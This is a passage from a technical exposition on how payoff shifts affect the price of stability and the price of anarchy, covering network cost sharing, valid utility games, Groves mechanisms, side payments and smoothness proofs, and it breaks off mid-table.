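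A planner who knows only the players' incentives can list the equilibria but cannot tell which one to propose. In the stag hunt, welfare is 8 if both hunt stag and 6 if both hunt hare, so the planner should propose stag. If we add 2 to each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts hare, welfare is still 8 if both hunt stag but rises to 10 if both hunt hare, so the planner should propose hare. The price of stability is 1 in both games.

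### When a shift can make the price arbitrarily large

We count only pure equilibria for now, and allow any shift that leaves every payoff nonnegative and the best equilibrium with positive welfare. In a finite game with at least one pure equilibrium, such shifts can make the price of stability arbitrarily large exactly when, for some player i, some combination t_-i of the other players' strategies is not part of any pure equilibrium.

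Suppose such a combination t_-i exists. We first add a constant to all payoffs to make them positive, then add M to player i's payoff whenever the others play t_-i. The others never play t_-i in an equilibrium, so welfare at every equilibrium stays the same. Welfare rises by M at the profiles where they play t_-i, so the price of stability grows without limit as M increases. If we start from the shift that makes every pure equilibrium a welfare maximum, the price starts at 1 and takes every higher value as M increases.

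Now suppose there is no such combination, and let t be any profile. For each player i, some pure equilibrium e has the others playing t_-i. Player i's strategy in e is a best reply to t_-i, so player i gets at least as much at e as at t. Nobody's payoff is negative, so player i's payoff at e is at most the total welfare at e, which is at most W*, the welfare of the best equilibrium. Each of the n players therefore gets at most W* at t, so total welfare at t is at most nW* and the price of stability is at most n. A shift does not change which profiles are equilibria, so this bound holds for every shift we allow.

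A two-player game passes the test if every strategy of both players appears in some pure equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma fails because nobody cooperates in equilibrium. Adding x to a player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates gives it a price of stability of 2 + x. The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes pass, so their price of stability never exceeds 2.

The test is harder to pass with more players. Suppose three players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. The only pure equilibria are the two in which everyone matches, so players 1 and 2 always match in equilibrium. If we add M to player 3's payoff whenever players 1 and 2 choose differently, the best equilibrium still has welfare 3, and the price is M/3 once M is above 3. In general, an equilibrium contains only one combination of strategies for player i's opponents, so a game with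 ten players and two strategies each needs at least 2⁹ = 512 pure equilibria to pass.

### A coordination game with a limit of 2

In the two-player version of this game, both strategies appear in an equilibrium, so the price of stability is at most 2. One way to raise it is to add M to player 1's payoff when player 2 plays A, and M to player 2's payoff when player 1 plays B.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
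|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | M + 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | M, M | 1, M + 1 |

Both players receive the bonus at (B,A), where welfare is 2M. But each equilibrium also includes one of the bonuses, which brings its welfare to M + 2. For M of at least 2, the price of stability is

2M/(M + 2).

This is 1.6 when M is 8 and 1.96 when M is 98. It approaches 2 but never reaches it.

The price of anarchy of the same game has no upper bound. If we instead add M to each player's payoff whenever the opponent plays A, welfare is 2M + 2 at (A,A) and 2 at (B,B). With M = 8, the price of anarchy is 9 and the price of stability is 1.

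For larger numbers of players, the limit of n is also the lowest that holds for every game that passes the test. Suppose that each of n players gets 1 if an even number of them choose A, and 0 otherwise. Any choices by n − 1 players can be part of an equilibrium, since the remaining player can always make the number even. Pick a profile t with an odd number of As, and add M to each player's payoff whenever the others play their choices in t. Everyone receives the bonus at t, but at most one player receives it in any equilibrium. Once M is large enough, the price of stability is therefore nM/(M + n), which approaches n as M grows. With three players and M = 27, it is 81/30 = 2.7.

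These limits depend on payoffs being nonnegative. Subtracting 4.9 from every payoff in the coordination game with M = 8 leaves welfare of 6.2 at (B,A) and 0.2 at each equilibrium, so the price of stability is 31. The price of stability can be infinite if the best equilibrium has zero welfare. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025) describes a game of this kind, whose only equilibrium has both players choosing zero in every period. Adding any positive constant to its welfare measure would make the price of stability finite.

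A planner might also propose a mixed equilibrium. The test is then whether, for each player i, the others play t_-i with positive probability in some equilibrium. If that probability is p_i, player i could expect at least p_i times their payoff at t by playing their own part of t, because no payoff is negative. Their equilibrium payoff must be at least as high, so their payoff at t is at most 1/p_i times the equilibrium's welfare. The price of stability is therefore at most n/p, where p is the smallest p_i. In matching pennies, n is 2 and p is 1/2, so the limit is 4, which is looser than the limit of 2 that we calculated directly for positive payoffs.

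With other equilibrium concepts, the price of stability may be less than 1. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that pays people to contribute content, and compares the result with the most valuable set of contributors whose costs fit the platform's budget. In this model, the ratio can fall below 1 for coarse correlated equilibria because the contributors' costs in such an equilibrium need to fit the budget only on average, while the costs of the benchmark set can never exceed it.

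### Costs have no such limit

The limit of n does not hold for games with costs, even if all costs are nonnegative. Suppose each player's cost in the coordination game is 1 if the players' choices differ and 0 if they match. Suppose we then add M to player 1's cost when player 2 plays B, and to player 2's cost when player 1 plays A.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0, M | M + 1, M + 1 |
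| **Player 1: B** | 1, 1 | M, 0 |

Both matches are still equilibria, each with a total cost of M, but (B,A) costs only 2. The price of stability is therefore M/2 for any M of at least 2.

The same method works in every game with costs that has a pure equilibrium and at least one pure profile t that is not an equilibrium. It adds M to each player's cost whenever any other player departs from t. The cost of t stays the same, and it is positive because some player could lower their own cost by switching. At every other profile, M is added to the cost of at least n − 1 players. The ratio of every equilibrium's cost to the cost of t therefore grows without bound as M increases.

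We needed a large bonus at t when working with payoffs, and if the game passes the test, some equilibrium also gets part of that bonus. With costs, we can instead raise the cost of the equilibria without adding to any player's cost at t.

### Sharing the cost of a network

The best-known price of stability comes from the network games of Anshelevich and colleagues, in which the players who use a link split its cost equally. Suppose n players want to connect to the same source. Player i can take either a private path that costs 1/i or a common path that costs 1 + ε in total, where ε is small and positive.

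The cheapest solution is for everyone to use the common path. But each player then pays (1 + ε)/n, and player n can pay 1/n by switching to their private path. After player n leaves, the others each pay (1 + ε)/(n − 1), so player n − 1 prefers to leave too, and so on until everyone uses a private path. This is the only equilibrium, because in any group of x players who share the common path, at least one has a private path costing 1/x or less. Its total cost is the harmonic number

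H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

As ε approaches 0, the price of stability approaches H_n, which is about 2.93 for ten players and grows roughly like the logarithm of n.

### The potential-function proof

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that H_n is the highest possible price of stability for all games of this kind, whatever the network. They used a potential, a function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player switches strategy. If x players use a link of cost c, the link contributes

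c(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x) = cH_x

to the potential. When another player joins, that player pays c/(x + 1), which is also the amount added to the potential.

The proof then has three steps:

- Every link in use contributes at least its cost c and at most cH_n. For any solution, the potential is therefore at least the total cost and at most H_n times the total cost.
- Start from the cheapest solution, and let players switch one at a time whenever this lowers their own cost. Each switch lowers the potential. There are finitely many solutions, so this process must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium.
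- The equilibrium's cost is at most its potential, which is at most the potential of the cheapest solution, which is at most H_n times the lowest cost.

The same argument applies to other potential games with costs. If the total cost is at most A times the potential, and the potential is at most B times the total cost, then the price of stability is at most AB. In the network game, A is 1 and B is H_n.

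When the total cost is a potential, A and B are both 1, so the price of stability is 1. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) uses this argument for several games in which agents form groups and two agents can trade places. When agents instead move between groups one at a time, the price of stability can exceed 1.

Without a potential function, the price of stability can be much higher. Suppose that players split the cost of a link in proportion to their weights, and that each player weighs more than all the lighter players combined. The common path costs 1, and each player's private path costs 1/2. The heaviest player on the common path always pays more than 1/2 and therefore switches to a private path. In the only equilibrium, all n players use their private paths, at a total cost of n/2. Sharing the common path would cost only 1 in total, so the price of stability for ten players is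 5.

The bound H_n cannot be improved for networks whose links run in only one direction, but it is too high when links work in both directions. *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2008) proves a bound that grows more slowly than H_n if all players want to reach the same destination. *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2014) replaces H_n with H_{n/2}, which for ten players lowers the bound from 2.93 to 2.28. Its proof bounds the cost of the solutions with the lowest potential, which are always equilibria but not always the cheapest ones. For some networks, their cost exceeds the optimum by a factor that grows without limit, though extremely slowly. This method therefore cannot show that the price of stability stays below a fixed number, even if it does.

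A planner can also use the proof to find a good equilibrium, but Anshelevich and colleagues show that the sequence of switches can be exponentially long. Deciding whether a network game has an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard.

### What a shift changes in the proof

Candogan and colleagues define a potential using only pairwise comparisons, so a payoff shift does not change it. The shift also does not change which switches benefit a player, or the equilibrium that a given sequence of those switches reaches. But it does change the total cost, and the proof depends on how the total cost is related to the potential.

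In the coordination game, for example, the potential is 1 when the players match and 0 when they don't. Before the shift, welfare is twice the potential, so the equilibria with the highest potential also have the highest welfare. After the shift with M = 8, welfare is 10 at each match and 16 at (B,A), where the potential is still 0. A planner who maximizes the potential finds the same equilibria as before, but they no longer have the highest welfare.

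The simplest shift in the network game is an unavoidable fee f that each player pays on any path. With ten players and a negligible ε, the price of stability becomes

(H_10 + 10f)/(1 + 10f).

| Fee per player | Cost of the equilibrium | Lowest cost | Price of stability | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.93 | 1 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 3.93 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 12.93 | 11 | 1.18 | 1.93 |

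The welfare lost at the equilibrium is the same in all three cases. Apt and Schäfer point out that adding a constant to the payoffs can change both the price of stability and the price of anarchy.

The bound H_n still holds when each player pays a fixed fee f. Anshelevich and colleagues extend their theorem to players who also have an individual cost that depends on their path, such as its length, and a fixed fee is a special case. If we add the fees to both the total cost and the potential, the potential is still between 1 and H_n times the total cost. But H_n is no longer tight. If C is the lowest cost of building the network, the equilibrium found by the proof costs at most H_nC + nf, so the price of stability is at most (H_nC + nf)/(C + nf). Our example attains this upper bound, up to the negligible ε.

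Anshelevich and colleagues allow the individual cost to be an arbitrary function, but their proof requires it to be nonnegative. If each of the ten players receives a rebate of 0.09, everyone's cost is still positive, because no path costs a player less than 0.1. The equilibrium now costs 2.03 and the cheapest solution 0.1, so the price of stability is about 20.3, far above H_10. The original potential of the cheapest solution is now 29.3 times its total cost, up from 2.93 times before the rebate.

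Shifts that depend on the other players can change the price in either direction:

- If each user of the common path causes a nuisance that costs every other player 1/9, the total harm per user is 1. Using the common path saves a player's private path, which costs at most 1. The cheapest solution is now for everyone to use a private path, so the price of stability is 1.
- If each player instead pays an extra 1 whenever at least one of the others does not use the common path, the equilibrium costs 12.93. The cheapest solution still costs 1, so the price is 12.93.

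The players' incentives and the potential are the same in both cases as in the original game.

Some bounds from this method still hold under conditions where bounds on the price of anarchy fail. For congestion games with linear delays and no construction costs, Anshelevich and colleagues obtain a price of stability of at most 2. Consider a resource that costs each of its x users ax + b. The users' total cost is ax² + bx, and the resource contributes ax(x + 1)/2 + bx to the potential. Twice this contribution exceeds the total cost by (a + b)x, which is nonnegative as long as a lone user's cost, a + b, is nonnegative. If a is also nonnegative, the potential is at most the total cost, so A is 2, B is 1 and the price of stability is at most 2.

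The coefficient b can therefore be negative, which the 5/2 bound on the price of anarchy does not allow. The price of stability is 1 in the two families of games that Piliouras and colleagues used to show that the price of anarchy has no limit.

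## Shifting payoffs on purpose when the objective is fixed

Any efficiency claim depends first on whether welfare means the sum of the payoffs in the table or a separate objective, W, that someone has fixed in advance. In the examples so far it was the sum, so a payoff shift could change it. With a separate objective, a shift changes neither the value of W at any profile nor the equilibria, so the welfare gap, the price of anarchy and the price of stability also stay the same, as long as we measure them all by W.

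Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two firms, and a regulator judges each outcome by the tonnes of pollution they avoid, which equal the original payoff totals of 4, 3, 3 and 2. If we subtract 2 from a firm's payoff whenever the other firm cooperates, mutual defection has the highest total payoff. But it avoids only 2 of a possible 4 tonnes, so the regulator's price of anarchy is still 2.

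### Tolls and refunds

Welfare under road pricing can be measured by travel time alone or by travel time plus tolls. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, stress that tolls change what drivers pay, but the operator still assesses the system by total travel time. Suppose the narrow road in Pigou's two-road example has a toll that drivers dislike as much as 30 minutes of travel. Drivers then split evenly between the roads, since the narrow road takes 30 minutes plus the toll and the wide road takes 60 minutes. Average travel time falls from 60 minutes to 45, the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy for travel time falls from 4/3 to 1. But if we count the toll as a loss, drivers gain nothing, because each still bears the equivalent of 60 minutes.

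Drivers can avoid the toll by changing roads, so it is not a payoff shift. But if the operator divides the revenue equally among all drivers, the refund is a shift, because no single driver can noticeably affect its size. The refund is worth 15 minutes to each driver and lowers everyone's cost to 45 minutes without changing the traffic.

### Paying players for what they add

In some systems, the designer can choose the payoffs outright. Chandan and colleagues describe networks of computer-controlled devices that each follow a payoff function the designer writes. These payoffs need not add up to W.

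The simplest choice is to give every device W itself as its payoff, which makes a common-interest game. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, set this beside marginal-contribution payoffs:

u_i(s) = W(s) − W(b_i, s_-i).

Here b_i is a fixed baseline action for player i. If the baseline is to do nothing, player i's payoff is W minus what W would be without player i. The subtracted term depends only on the other players' actions, so this game is the common-interest game plus a payoff shift. W is a potential for both games, so every maximum of W is an equilibrium, and the price of stability measured by W is 1.

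For example, suppose two sensors each watch either target A, worth 5, or target B, worth 4. W is the total value of the targets that at least one sensor watches.

| | Both watch A | Sensor 1 on A, sensor 2 on B | Sensor 1 on B, sensor 2 on A | Both watch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Common-interest payoffs | 5, 5 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 4, 4 |
| Marginal-contribution payoffs | 0, 0 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 0, 0 |

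When both sensors watch the same target, neither adds anything, so both get 0. When they split, each gets the value of its own target. The shift subtracts 5 from a sensor's payoff when the other watches A and 4 when the other watches B. If both are watching A, a sensor that moves to B gains 4 under either rule.

The pure equilibria are the two ways to split, and both maximise W. In the mixed equilibrium, each sensor watches A with probability 5/9, and expected W is about 6.78. Including this equilibrium, the price of anarchy is 9/6.78, or about 1.33, under both rules. If we defined welfare as the sum of the payoffs, the price of anarchy would still be 1.33 for the common-interest game. It would be 2.025 for the marginal-contribution game, because the payoffs there add up to about 4.44 in the mixed equilibrium.

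Piliouras and colleagues note that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning use the same marginal-contribution formula under the name "wonderful life utility". The reinforcement learning researchers use it for credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result.

Other games may have pure equilibria where W is well below its maximum, but some learning rules avoid them. Brown and colleagues study one called log-linear learning, in which players revise their actions one at a time and choose better actions with higher probability. As mistakes become rare, the players spend almost all their time at maxima of W. This holds for both payoff rules because the choice probabilities depend only on payoff differences.

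### Valid utility games

Marginal-contribution payoffs make the best outcome an equilibrium, but they don't rule out bad equilibria. Vetta (2002) found conditions under which no equilibrium can be worse than half the optimum. Grimsman, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, state them for players who each choose a set of items, such as targets to watch, where W depends on which items at least one player chooses:

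- W is zero if nobody chooses anything, never falls when players choose more items, and has diminishing returns. An item adds at most as much to a larger collection as to a smaller one that it contains.
- Each player's payoff is at least their marginal contribution to W.
- The payoffs add up to at most W.

A game that meets these conditions is a valid utility game, and its price of anarchy measured by W is at most 2. To prove this, let e be an equilibrium and o a profile with the highest W:

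- Combining the items in e and o gives at least as much value as o alone, because extra items never lower W.
- By diminishing returns, adding all of o's items to e raises W by at most the sum of what each player's part of o would add to the other players' choices in e.
- By the second condition, each of these additions is at most the payoff that the player would get by switching from e to their part of o. Since e is an equilibrium, this is at most the player's payoff at e.
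- By the third condition, the payoffs at e add up to at most W(e). W(o) is therefore at most W(e) + W(e).

*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives a two-player example that reaches the bound. Described with sensors, the example has two targets worth 1 each. Sensor 1 can watch either target, while sensor 2 can only watch the first target or switch off. With marginal-contribution payoffs, it is an equilibrium for sensor 1 to watch the first target while sensor 2 is off, because sensor 1 gets 1 from either target and sensor 2 would add nothing by switching on. This equilibrium has W = 1, while the optimum is W = 2, with sensor 1 watching the second target and sensor 2 the first.

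Without diminishing returns, the bound fails. If the original example gains a third target, worth 100 but only when both sensors watch it, then watching it together is the best outcome and an equilibrium. Splitting between A and B is still an equilibrium, because a sensor that moves alone to the new target adds nothing there. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 100/9, or about 11, although the price of stability is 1.

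*Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) restates two further results by Vetta. If extra items can lower W, a similar bound holds with an additional term that may weaken it. If extra items cannot lower W, the bound of 2 tightens to 1 + c, where the curvature c measures how strongly returns diminish. The curvature is 0 if contributions never overlap, in which case every equilibrium is optimal. It is 1 in the sensor examples with diminishing returns, because a second sensor on a target adds nothing. Both results cover mixed equilibria.

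The common-interest game with targets A and B does not meet Vetta's third condition, because when both sensors watch A, their payoffs add up to 10 but W is 5. The bound of 2 still applies, because the marginal-contribution game meets all three conditions and has the same equilibria and the same W. Chandan and colleagues study bounds for games whose payoffs do not add up to the objective, where a standard proof method may give too high a bound.

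A designer can also choose payoffs that satisfy Vetta's conditions but create different incentives. Suppose two sensors choose between targets worth 5 and 2, and sensors watching the same target split its value equally. If both watch the first target, each gets 2.5 and would get only 2 by moving, so both stay and W is 5 instead of 7. Under marginal-contribution payoffs, one of them would move. No shift can turn one rule into the other, because the gain from moving is −0.5 under equal sharing and 2 under marginal contributions.

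Changing the incentives can also help, whereas shifting payoffs alone cannot raise the value of any equilibrium. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) designs payoffs for games in which players divide themselves among resources with diminishing returns. With these payoffs, every equilibrium reaches at least 1 − c/e of the optimum, where c is the maximum curvature of the resources' values and e is about 2.718. Even when c is 1, this guarantees 63% of the optimum, while Vetta's general bound guarantees 50%.

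### When players cannot see each other

These guarantees assume that each player knows what all the others are doing. Grimsman and colleagues study devices that treat any device they cannot observe as absent. The worst-case guarantee then depends on the number of groups, where two devices are in the same group if they observe each other and the same other devices. With k groups, an equilibrium may reach only 1/(1 + k) of the optimum. Among four devices, cutting three of the twelve observation links can put every device in its own group, which lowers the guarantee from 1/2 to 1/5.

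Missing information can also make a payoff shift matter. Suppose that sensor 1 cannot see which target sensor 2 is watching. It must then replace the two payoffs that each of its actions might have with a single number. Brown and colleagues consider several ways to do this, including taking the highest, the lowest or the average. For targets worth 5 and 4, sensor 1 compares these numbers:

| How sensor 1 evaluates an action | Common interest: A, B | Marginal contribution: A, B |
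|---|---|---|
| Highest possible payoff | 9, 9 | 5, 4 |
| Lowest possible payoff | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Average payoff | 7, 6.5 | 2.5, 2 |

If sensor 1 compares A and B by their highest payoffs, it is indifferent under common-interest payoffs but prefers A under marginal contributions. If it compares them by their lowest payoffs, it prefers A under common-interest payoffs but is indifferent under marginal contributions. The results differ because the highest or lowest payoffs from A and B may occur at different choices by sensor 2, so the shift may subtract different amounts from them. Averaging gives sensor 2's choices the same weights for both actions, so the shift cancels and A is better by 0.5 under both payoff rules.

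Brown and colleagues prove that losing one link, so that one player can no longer see another, can make every equilibrium arbitrarily bad, even if the unseen player has almost no effect on the first player's payoff. This happens in some games whose potential is W, whichever of a broad class of evaluation rules the first player uses. Each of these games is a common-interest game plus a payoff shift. Without the shift, a player who loses sight of one other player can evaluate each action by its highest possible payoff, and every maximum of W then remains an equilibrium.

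### Groves payments

A designer can set a sensor's payoffs in software without spending money, but may have to pay players who are people. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that work on valid utility games typically assumes no budget limit and no private costs of taking part. Their model includes a budget limit and private costs. The standard sharing rule, based on the Shapley value, pays each contributor their average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. Under this rule, the game in their model may have no pure equilibrium.

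Money also matters when a group must make a decision but only its members know how much each outcome is worth to them. In a Groves mechanism, the members report their values, and an organiser picks the outcome with the highest reported total. Each member i then receives an amount equal to the value that everyone else reported for this outcome, minus a charge C_-i that does not depend on i's report. Member i's payoff is therefore

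(i's own value) + (the others' reported value) − C_-i.

When i is truthful, the organiser maximises the sum of the first two terms, so i cannot increase it by lying. Truthful reporting is therefore a best reply whatever the others report. The charge depends only on the others' reports, so changing it is a payoff shift. Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* explains that without the charge, each member's payoff equals the value of the outcome to the whole group, which would take an enormous budget to fund.

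The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism sets the charge to the highest total value that the others could have had without member i. Truthful members then get their marginal contributions, as the sensors did. When there is one item to allocate, the mechanism is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 5. The first bidder wins, pays 8 and gains 2, while the others get nothing. The 8 goes to the organiser. This is useful if the organiser is selling the item, but a loss to the group if, for example, the bidders are housemates deciding who can use a car they own together.

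Returning a third of the revenue to each bidder is not a payoff shift, because the refund changes incentives. The second bidder's own bid sets the price, so raising it from 8 to 9.9 would raise that bidder's refund from 2.67 to 3.3.

Cavallo's refund gives each bidder 1/n of the second-highest bid among the other n − 1 bidders. Here the bids are 10, 8 and 5. The two highest bidders each get 5/3, because the second-highest bid among the others is 5, and the lowest bidder gets 8/3, because it is 8. No bidder can affect their own refund, so the incentives are the same as in the Vickrey auction.

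| | First bidder | Second bidder | Third bidder | Bidders' total | Kept by the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves without a charge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Vickrey auction | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| With Cavallo's refund | 11/3 | 5/3 | 8/3 | 8 | 2 |

In every row, the bidder who values the item at 10 gets it, so the allocation is worth 10. If W is this value, the truthful equilibrium is optimal under all three payment rules. If W is instead what the bidders have left after payments, the refund raises it from 2 to 8.

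The refund can change which equilibrium is better for the bidders. The Vickrey auction has other equilibria besides the truthful one. In one of them, the third bidder bids 12 and the others bid 0. The third bidder wins and pays nothing, and neither of the others wants to pay 12 to win. The value of the allocation is only 5, but the bidders keep all of it, while in the truthful equilibrium they keep only 2. Both equilibria remain with Cavallo's refund. The bidders still get 5 when the third bidder wins, since all the refunds are zero, but truthful bidding now gives them 8. The value of the allocation is higher in the truthful equilibrium under both rules, at 10 compared with 5.

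### How much money can a shift return?

*Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2013) shows that every Groves mechanism is the VCG mechanism plus a rebate to each member that depends only on the others' reports. In many settings, only Groves mechanisms always select the outcome with the highest value and make truthful reporting optimal, so choosing among mechanisms with these properties means choosing a payoff shift.

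If no outsider provides funding, the rebates must not exceed what the VCG mechanism collects. Cavallo's refund meets this condition because, whatever a bidder does, the price is at least the second-highest of the other bids. Each bidder gets 1/n of this guaranteed minimum, so the n refunds together cannot exceed the price. The organiser keeps (2/n) × (second-highest bid − third-highest bid), which is 2/3 × (8 − 5) = 2 in the example. With a fourth bidder who values the item at 4, the organiser keeps 1.5 and the bidders get back 6.5 of the 8. If valuations have an upper limit, the amount kept approaches zero as the number of bidders grows.

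Other decisions may leave no room for rebates. Guo and colleagues describe a result by Moulin (1986) for a group that chooses among finitely many costless alternatives, where members may assign any values to them. In this setting, no other Groves mechanism that avoids a deficit raises the members' total payoff above VCG's in some cases without lowering it in others. In an auction, by contrast, everyone knows that a bidder gets nothing from an item that goes to someone else, which guarantees some revenue to return.

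### Side payments that change incentives

A payment can depend on the recipient's own action, and it then changes incentives. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, study players who can make binding promises of this kind before a game. Their first example is the running prisoner's dilemma with 2 subtracted from every payoff. Each player promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating, which exactly offsets the gain from defecting and makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If each promises 1.5 instead, the game becomes:

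| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Player 1: D** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now pays 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The payments only move money between the players, so the total payoffs are still 4, 3, 3 and 2. The price of anarchy falls from 2 to 1 because the equilibrium has moved to the outcome with the highest total. The earlier shift that subtracts 1 when the opponent cooperates also lowers the price of anarchy to 1, but the players still defect.

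Each promise encourages one player to cooperate by paying them 1.5 if they do. The payer loses 1.5 whenever the recipient cooperates, whatever the payer does, so this loss is a payoff shift. If a sponsor funded the payments instead, the players would have the same incentives, but mutual cooperation would give them a total of 7 instead of 4.

Players may also use promises to gain at others' expense. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the game of Chicken:

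| | Player 2: swerve | Player 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The game has two pure equilibria, (swerve, straight) with welfare 3 and (straight, swerve) with welfare 2. Suppose player 1 promises player 2 a payment of 20 if the outcome is (swerve, straight). Player 1 would then get −19 from that outcome, so going straight is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2 swerves. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, but the promise removes the equilibrium with the highest welfare and raises the price of stability from 1 to 1.5. Geffner and colleagues build on work by Jackson and Wilkie, who showed that when all players can make unlimited promises at once, even a game with a Pareto optimal equilibrium can end up with only inefficient ones.

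Geffner and colleagues propose that players make their promises in small steps. In each round, every player can add promises up to a fixed limit, and another round follows only if everyone agrees. They prove that, except in some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division of the highest possible welfare that gives every player more than they get in a given equilibrium of the original game.

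In one of their examples, two players each choose A or B. Their payoffs are 0,0 at (A,A), 10,−3 at (B,B), and −2,−2 if their choices differ. The only equilibrium is (A,A), because player 2 would leave (B,B). If player 1 promised just 1 for playing (B,B), player 2 would have no reason to leave it, but would get −2 there, compared with 0 at the original equilibrium. With a limit of 1 per round, player 1 can promise 1 more in each of six rounds, until (B,B) gives the players 4 and 3. If anyone departs from this plan, the rounds stop and both play A. This threat is credible throughout because a player who leaves (A,A) alone loses 2, and a single promise of at most 1 cannot make that profitable.

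## Checking whether the proof of a bound survives a shift

Roughgarden showed that a method called a smoothness argument proves both the bound of 5/2 for congestion games with affine costs and the bound of 2 for valid utility games. Such a proof combines a statement about players' incentives with a statement about total costs. A payoff shift doesn't affect the statement about incentives but can make the one about total costs false, so we can check a bound by finding which steps of its proof the shift affects.

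### Smoothness arguments

Let C_i(s) be player i's cost at profile s, and let C(s) be the sum of all n players' costs. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for some λ above 0 and μ below 1, if every two profiles s and t satisfy

C_1(t_1, s_-1) + ... + C_n(t_n, s_-n) ≤ λC(t) + μC(s).

Each term on the left is one player's cost after switching alone from s to their part of t. The players do not switch together, so the left side is usually not the total cost of any single profile.

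Let e be an equilibrium and o a profile with the lowest total cost. The bound follows in three lines:

- C(e) = C_1(e) + ... + C_n(e), by definition.
- This is at most C_1(o_1, e_-1) + ... + C_n(o_n, e_-n), because no player can lower their cost by switching alone from e.
- This is at most λC(o) + μC(e), by smoothness.

Subtracting μC(e) gives (1 − μ)C(e) ≤ λC(o), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

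To get 5/2, consider a resource that costs each of its x users ax + b. Suppose z players use it at s and y players use it at t. A player who switches alone adds at most one user, so each of the y players would pay at most a(z + 1) + b for it. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias noticed that

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

for all whole numbers y and z from 0 upwards. The two sides are equal when y is 1 and z is 1 or 2. The inequality fails at z = 1.5, so the proof depends on players being indivisible. Multiply it by a, and add by ≤ (5/3)by + (1/3)bz, which is true because b is not negative:

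y[a(z + 1) + b] ≤ (5/3)(ay + b)y + (1/3)(az + b)z.

The right side is 5/3 of the resource's total cost at t plus 1/3 of its total cost at s. Summing over all resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which bounds the price of anarchy by (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2. The step involving b does not hold for the negative intercepts that Piliouras and colleagues allow.

### Why the bound covers more than Nash equilibria

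The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once, to show that no player gains by switching to their strategy in o. Smoothness holds at every profile s, whether or not s is an equilibrium.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player expects to gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing o_i, so the second line of the proof holds on average. The third line holds at every profile the mediator might draw, so it also holds on average. The expected total cost is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) times C(o). Mixed and correlated equilibria are special cases of coarse correlated equilibria, so the same bound applies to them.

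The same averaging works over time. When players repeat the game, several simple learning algorithms guarantee no-regret play, meaning that each player's average cost is at most what their best fixed strategy would have given, plus an amount that shrinks towards zero. Under no-regret play, the long-run average of total cost satisfies the bound, even if the players' strategies never converge.

Because smoothness bounds also cover mixed equilibria, the method sometimes cannot prove a bound that holds only for pure equilibria. In one of Roughgarden's examples, four players each choose one of six machines, and each player's cost is the number of players on their machine. In every pure equilibrium the players choose different machines and each has a cost of 1, which is optimal. In a mixed equilibrium where everyone chooses uniformly at random, each player's expected cost is 1 + 3/6 = 1.5. No smoothness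 argument can therefore give a bound below 1.5 for this game, although its price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1.

Roughgarden also extends the method to approximate equilibria, in which no player's cost is more than 1 + ε times what it would be if they switched strategies. For affine congestion games the bound becomes 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), which is about 2.89 when ε is 0.1. A shift can also change whether an outcome meets this equilibrium condition. A player who could lower their cost from 10 to 9 meets the condition for ε = 0.2. If we subtract 8 from both costs, they become 2 and 1, and the player no longer meets the condition.

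### Where the shift enters

We can separate incentives from totals by subtracting C(s) from both sides of the smoothness condition:

the sum over players of [C_i(t_i, s_-i) − C_i(s)] ≤ λC(t) − (1 − μ)C(s).

The left side now contains only pairwise comparisons, which a payoff shift never changes. The right side contains only total costs. If a shift adds D(s) to the total cost at each profile s, the right side changes by

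λD(t) − (1 − μ)D(s).

The proof still works with the same λ and μ if this change is never negative. A balanced shift meets this condition because D is zero everywhere. Adding a positive constant K at every profile also meets it, because the right side then rises by (λ + μ − 1)K, and setting t equal to s in the original condition shows that λ + μ is at least 1 whenever total cost is positive. Subtracting a constant lowers the right side unless λ + μ is exactly 1, and the proof fails if the inequality had less slack than this drop.

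The three-player congestion game that reaches 5/2 has no slack. If everyone takes the long route, each player would pay the same after switching alone to the short one, so the left side is 0. The right side, with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, depends on the shift:

| Change to each player's cost | Total, all long | Total, all short | Right side | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
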